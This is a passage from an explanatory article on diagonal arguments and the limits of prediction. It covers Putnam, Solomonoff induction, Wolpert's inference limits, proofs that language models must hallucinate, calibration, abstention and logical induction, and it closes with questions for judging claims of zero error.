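The miscalibration can be slight in Oakes's version, since a forecast of 51% produces a chance of 49%. But the all-or-nothing rule in step 3 guarantees a large error. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses that rule to show that no program can learn every pattern.

### Why no program can learn every pattern

If the forecaster is a program, a computer can run it and carry out all four steps, so the record that defeats it is also computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this fact in 1963 to argue against Rudolf Carnap's project to develop a general logic of induction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) recounts that Putnam thought of such a logic as the design for a "learning machine". He wanted the machine to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually. No machine can meet both requirements,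 because the diagonal record for any computable machine is itself a computable pattern that the machine never learns to predict.

Mercier and colleagues examine a related conflict for systems that assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic. If a system gives every true statement a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0, no program can compute its probabilities. No formula of arithmetic can even define them, because such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If the probabilities only have to respect what is provable, they can be defined, but in the paper's framework they still cannot be computed.

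In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that some researchers describe as a solution to the problem of induction. One version mixes the predictions of all computable forecasters, giving each a starting weight and raising the weights of those that predict well. As with the Bayesian program in the second section, its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any forecaster in the mixture by at most a fixed amount. The mixture therefore learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable.

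Solomonoff also proposed a version that includes programs that may never finish, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous. A computer can approximate the probability this version gives to a whole sequence, using estimates that only rise towards the right value. But to predict the next digit, the computer has to divide the probability of the sequence with that digit added by the probability of the sequence without it. The two estimates rise at different times, so their ratio can go up or down, and nobody can be sure that a later estimate of the ratio is better than an earlier one.

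Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation eventually. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable forecaster, and the diagonal argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal. Every usable learner works in some possible worlds and fails in others, so a claim that it makes no errors always includes an assumption about the world.

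### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends the argument from programs to any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers, even one more powerful than any computer. Suppose a computer must display its answer to the question "Does your display show 'no' at noon?" at noon. Either answer will be wrong, because showing "yes" makes the right answer "no", and showing "no" makes it "yes".

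In Wolpert's example, a computer in a deterministic universe is asked at noon to predict something about the evening. In some possible states of that universe, the computer's display shows "yes" at noon, and the laws of physics determine what each of those states becomes by evening. The computer is asked whether the universe's evening state will be outside this set of evening states. The right answer is yes exactly when the display does not show "yes" at noon. More computing time doesn't help, and neither does programming the correct answer into the computer beforehand. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that sufficient knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future.

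Wolpert also proves that for any single question, some device can answer it correctly. For example, a second computer that observes the first one's display could answer the question about the evening. He adds that the limit is often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions, not all possible ones.

The limit matters more when a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. If an app predicts a traffic jam and drivers avoid the road, the jam may not form. A person's birthday, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a model answers.

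### Proofs that language models must give false answers

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies the diagonal argument to language models. It treats a model as a program that always finishes with an answer, and the truth as a function that gives each question one right answer. The paper says a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

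The proof starts with a numbered list of models, such as all those whose running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length, with each stage of training as a separate entry. It also numbers all possible questions, and defines the right answer to question n as one that none of the first n models gives. The table shows how this might begin if the answers are whole numbers and the right answer is always the smallest one that those models don't give.

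| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 answers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 answers | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 answers | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right answer | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Model 2 gets question 0 right, but it gets question 2 and every later question wrong. Likewise, each model is wrong about the question with its own number and every question after it, so it gives infinitely many false answers. A simpler version of the proof contradicts only the answers on the table's diagonal, which gives the argument its name.

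The proof by Xu and colleagues is valid, but it constructs the ground truth from the models' own answers. It shows that for every model there is a possible ground truth about which the model is wrong, which doesn't imply that every model is wrong about the actual one. In the same sense, a pocket calculator that adds perfectly "hallucinates" relative to a world in which every sum is one larger. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. The result does apply to a model that is supposed to learn any computable function, a task close to what Putnam had already shown to be impossible. But it doesn't show that a model must make errors if it only has to be right about this world.

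Papers published in 2025 repeat the argument with some changes. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that choose their answers at random. It numbers the questions and the models, and gives each question a single wrong answer, the one that the model with the same number is most likely to give. This guarantees very little error. If there are a million possible answers, the most likely one may have a probability of only one in a million, and the model would be right the rest of the time.

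*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) correctly states that every model fails on infinitely many questions, but its printed proof doesn't establish this. The proof chooses the right answer to question k to contradict the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. The construction in the table does establish the statement.

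Both papers also use the halting problem, where the right answer doesn't depend on the model. The problem is to say whether a given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. A language model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem. But these errors could all involve programs too long for anyone to write, because a large enough table could hold the right answers for all shorter ones.

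For bounded models, running time is a more practical obstacle. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The rule is trivial, but for n = 30 the list has more than a billion entries, and it doubles each time n increases by one. No model with a fixed limit on computation can complete the list for every n.

### Whether looking things up avoids the proofs

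Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about single models doesn't apply to a model that uses outside knowledge, such as a database. Shi and colleagues go further and call retrieval an "absolute escape". They prove that a model makes no errors if it can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the right answer to every question. But their result holds by definition, because the proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle replies.

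A real database holds only what somebody has put in it. A model and a fixed database together are also a program, so one can construct a truth that contradicts them. Retrieval still helps because it supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to store.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves two results that seem to conflict. For some possible set of correct answers, every computable model is wrong on infinitely many questions. But whatever the correct answers are, enough correct training data can make the probability of a false answer as small as one likes.

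The results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose question 1 arises half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it makes an error only about once in a million uses.

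The positive result relies on a simple program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty answer to anything else. Very long questions are rare, so one can choose a length that few questions exceed. With enough data, the program will have seen nearly all the shorter questions people are likely to ask. The proof assumes nothing about grammar, meaning or whether the truth is computable.

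The data this requires grows exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use the program to show that the diagonal argument alone sets no minimum on how often a model gives false answers, and they don't recommend it for practical use. They conclude that when false answers are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

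A bounded model can also be too small, since the memorising program needs enough storage for its data. The 11% limit in the million-facts example holds however good the training data is, and unlike the diagonal argument, it implies an error rate. For models in use, the measured rates of false answers in the previous section are better evidence than either argument.

Probability is also a poor guide if an opponent chooses the questions. An opponent who knows which question causes a failure can produce it every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million uses.

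### What a system must leave unanswered

A system that declines every question gives no false answers, so the useful question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura shows that for some domains, no program that always stops can answer every question that has a provable answer without also giving some false answers. This follows directly from classical computability results, as he points out, and again rests on a diagonal argument.

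Suppose a program F answers questions of the form "If program P receives its own text as input, does it stop and print 1?" F always replies yes, no or "I don't know". It must say yes whenever P prints 1 and no whenever P prints 0. In every other case, including when P never stops, it may say "I don't know". Every question that F must answer yes or no has a provable answer, because the complete run of P is a proof.

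Suppose a program D runs F on this question for any program it receives. D prints 0 if F answers yes, and 1 if F answers no or abstains. When D receives its own text, it must print 0 or 1. If it prints 1, the correct answer is yes, but F answered no or abstained. If it prints 0, the correct answer is no, but F answered yes. F fails in both cases, so no such F can exist.

A program could search all possible proofs until it found one that settled the question. It would eventually answer every question with a provable answer but run forever on the others. A bounded model has to stop at some point. For example, it could search all proofs of up to 1,000 steps and decline to answer if none settles the question. If the axioms are true and the model checks proofs correctly, it never gives a false answer, but it leaves unanswered every question whose shortest proof is longer. Raising the limit lets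 it answer more questions, but no program can calculate, for every statement, a limit high enough to find a proof if one exists.

Unlike the model that stores only half of the million facts, the proof-searching program already contains everything required to derive the answers it misses, but it can't determine how long the derivation will take. Imamura's result covers the worst case and doesn't estimate how often a useful system would have to decline to answer.

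### Forecasts that stay calibrated on any sequence

Step 3 of the diagonal argument uses the forecast to set the outcome. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that if a forecaster chooses its forecasts partly at random, it can become calibrated on any sequence. They assume, as Hu and colleagues do for recalibration, that the outcome can't depend on the current random choice.

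Foster's *A Proof of Calibration via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) gives a simple method in which the forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and always forecasts the middle of a bin, such as 0.55 or 0.65. For each bin, the forecaster calculates the share of past days with that forecast on which the event happened. If the share is above the bin's upper edge, those forecasts have been too low, and if it is below the lower edge, they have been too high.

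If some bin has a share within its edges, or has not been used yet, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, every bin has been either too low or too high. Since no share is below 0 or above 1, the lowest bin must have been too low and the highest too high, so some bin that has been too low lies directly below one that has been too high.

Suppose these two bins meet at 0.6. The forecaster uses a weighted coin to choose between 0.55 and 0.65. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.55 makes the lower bin's record worse, while a forecast of 0.65 makes the upper bin's record better. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The forecaster can weight the coin so that the expected harm and improvement cancel whether or not the event happens. The remaining error is mostly chance variation, which becomes small compared with the number of days. In the long run, the share of days on which the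 event happens is within or very close to the bin's edges for every frequently used bin, and narrower bins give better calibration.

The guarantee can fail if someone who sees the forecast can then influence the outcome, as with the traffic app. Calibration also doesn't imply accuracy, as in the example of the strictly alternating coin.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a stock market. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if false. A probability of 50% means the program will buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

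The program is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. The traders are also programs, and their running time on day n is at most a fixed power of n. Suppose on day n the market trades shares in the statement that the digit of pi at position 10^n is a 7. As far as anyone knows, no trader can work out such digits in time, and about a tenth of them are 7s. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader who kept selling would gain about 20 cents per share on average. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents.

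*Logical Induction* also deals with statements about the program's own prices, such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". As in step 3 of the diagonal argument, the statement is false if the price is 50 cents or more and true if it is lower. With one such statement for each day, the prices approach 50 cents. The traders can't exploit this because their trades must change continuously with the price, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

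Each of these statements is still either true or false, so its right price is one dollar or nothing, and a price near 50 cents is far from both. Logical induction prevents traders from exploiting its prices, but the prices can still be wrong. It is consistent with Putnam's argument because it is guaranteed to learn only patterns that a program can write down within the traders' time limits, and the diagonal record for a logical inductor takes longer than that to compute. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, with no date by which the prices must be good, and the logical inductor needs far more computation than the traders.

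### Questions to ask about a claim of zero error

- Which questions does the claim cover? One can prove that a program correctly adds any two ten-digit numbers. Nobody can prove that a model answers every medical question correctly, because nobody has a complete list of the questions and their right answers.
- Does the claim rest on a proof or on tests? A proof applies to a particular program and a written description of what it should do. The program in use may be different, or the description may leave out something that users need. For tests without an error, dividing 3 by the number of independent tests gives the limit on the error rate.
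- Who decides what counts as an error? If the checker notices only half of the false answers, 3,000 tests without a reported error give a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.
- May the system decline, and how often does it? A system that answers 1% of questions and is never wrong may be useful, but not to someone who needs answers to the other 99%.
- Who chooses the questions? Tests on ordinary users' questions don't show what happens when an opponent searches for failures.
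- Can the outcome depend on the answer? If people can see a forecast and act against it, even a forecaster that chooses its forecasts at random loses its guarantee.
- Has anything changed since the proof or the tests? A new version of the model, different documents or a new group of users can each introduce errors that the earlier evidence didn't cover.

A claim that errors are unavoidable should also specify which system errs, on which questions, and how often. The diagonal argument establishes only the first two, and it relies on the questions or the correct answers being chosen after the system is fixed.
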